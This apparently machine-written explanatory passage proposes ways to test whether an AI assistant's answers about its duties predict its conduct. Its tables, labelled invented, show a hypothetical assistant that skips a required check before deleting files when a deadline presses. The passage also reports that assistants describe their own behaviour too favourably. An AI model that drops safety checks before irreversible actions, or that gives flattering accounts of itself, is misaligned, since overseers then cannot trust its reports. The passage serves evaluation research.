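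For the statement, the researcher would ask the assistant, in many different wordings, whether it has a duty to check. For recognition, the assistant would read the workspace without being able to change anything, and say what, if anything, needed to happen before the deletion. For conduct, it would do the job with working tools, sometimes with plenty of time and sometimes with a deadline it would miss if it checked. Missing the deadline would count as a setback to the task, without assuming that the assistant minds.

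The numbers below are invented.

| Invented results | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it has a duty to check | 98% | 97% |
| Correctly judges whether a case calls for a check | 90% | 89% |
| Checks when needed, with plenty of time | 86% | 84% |
| Checks when needed, but misses the deadline | 71% | 22% |

The last row shows that B usually drops the check when it is inconvenient. The first two rows alone would make the assistants look interchangeable.

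The researcher would then ask B to predict, for each kind of case, how often it would check under a deadline. As a control, the researcher would ask the same question about capable AI agents in general and have A predict its own behavior. This invented table shows two possible outcomes.

| Invented correlations | B describes AI agents in general | B describes itself |
|---|---|---|
| B's prediction about itself, with B's conduct | 0.45 | 0.60 |
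| B's prediction about AI agents in general, with B's conduct | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| A's prediction about itself, with B's conduct | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| B's prediction about itself, with A's conduct | 0.43 | 0.20 |

In the first outcome, a correlation of 0.45 would look like self-knowledge if the researcher left out the controls. In the second, B's answers fit only B. The test works only if the two assistants tend to skip the check in different cases, which the researcher can see from their measured conduct. With 40 kinds of case, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.67, so the researcher would also need several hundred kinds of case or many more assistants.

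A model can pass the recognition test by reacting to superficial details. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out a character's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. The sign that the folder is in use should therefore vary across several versions of the workspaces, appearing in a log in one and in a colleague's message in another.

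### Which of the three a survey can reach

A survey can record what an assistant says about its duties, and can do so precisely if it asks the question in enough different ways. If an answer expresses a rule, it may accurately describe the rule the assistant learned to state. These answers are useful to someone who wants to know how the assistant will talk to customers about its mistakes.

A survey can also measure how well an assistant recognizes a problem, if it presents cases to judge instead of asking the assistant how good it is at spotting them. The assistant judges each case in its answer, so the researcher can mark the judgment right or wrong without relying on how the assistant describes itself. The result applies only to cases like those in the survey, and it may overstate how often the assistant would notice the problem in the middle of other work.

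On present evidence, a survey can't show how an AI assistant will behave. Asking an assistant what it would do produces a forecast about AI assistants in general, and that forecast tends to be too favourable. Asking what agents in general would do produces a forecast that is about as accurate but less flattering. Pressing the assistant for candour doesn't solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar pushed models to admit to more misconduct, for example by discouraging answers of zero, the models admitted more, but their predictions matched their behaviour less well.
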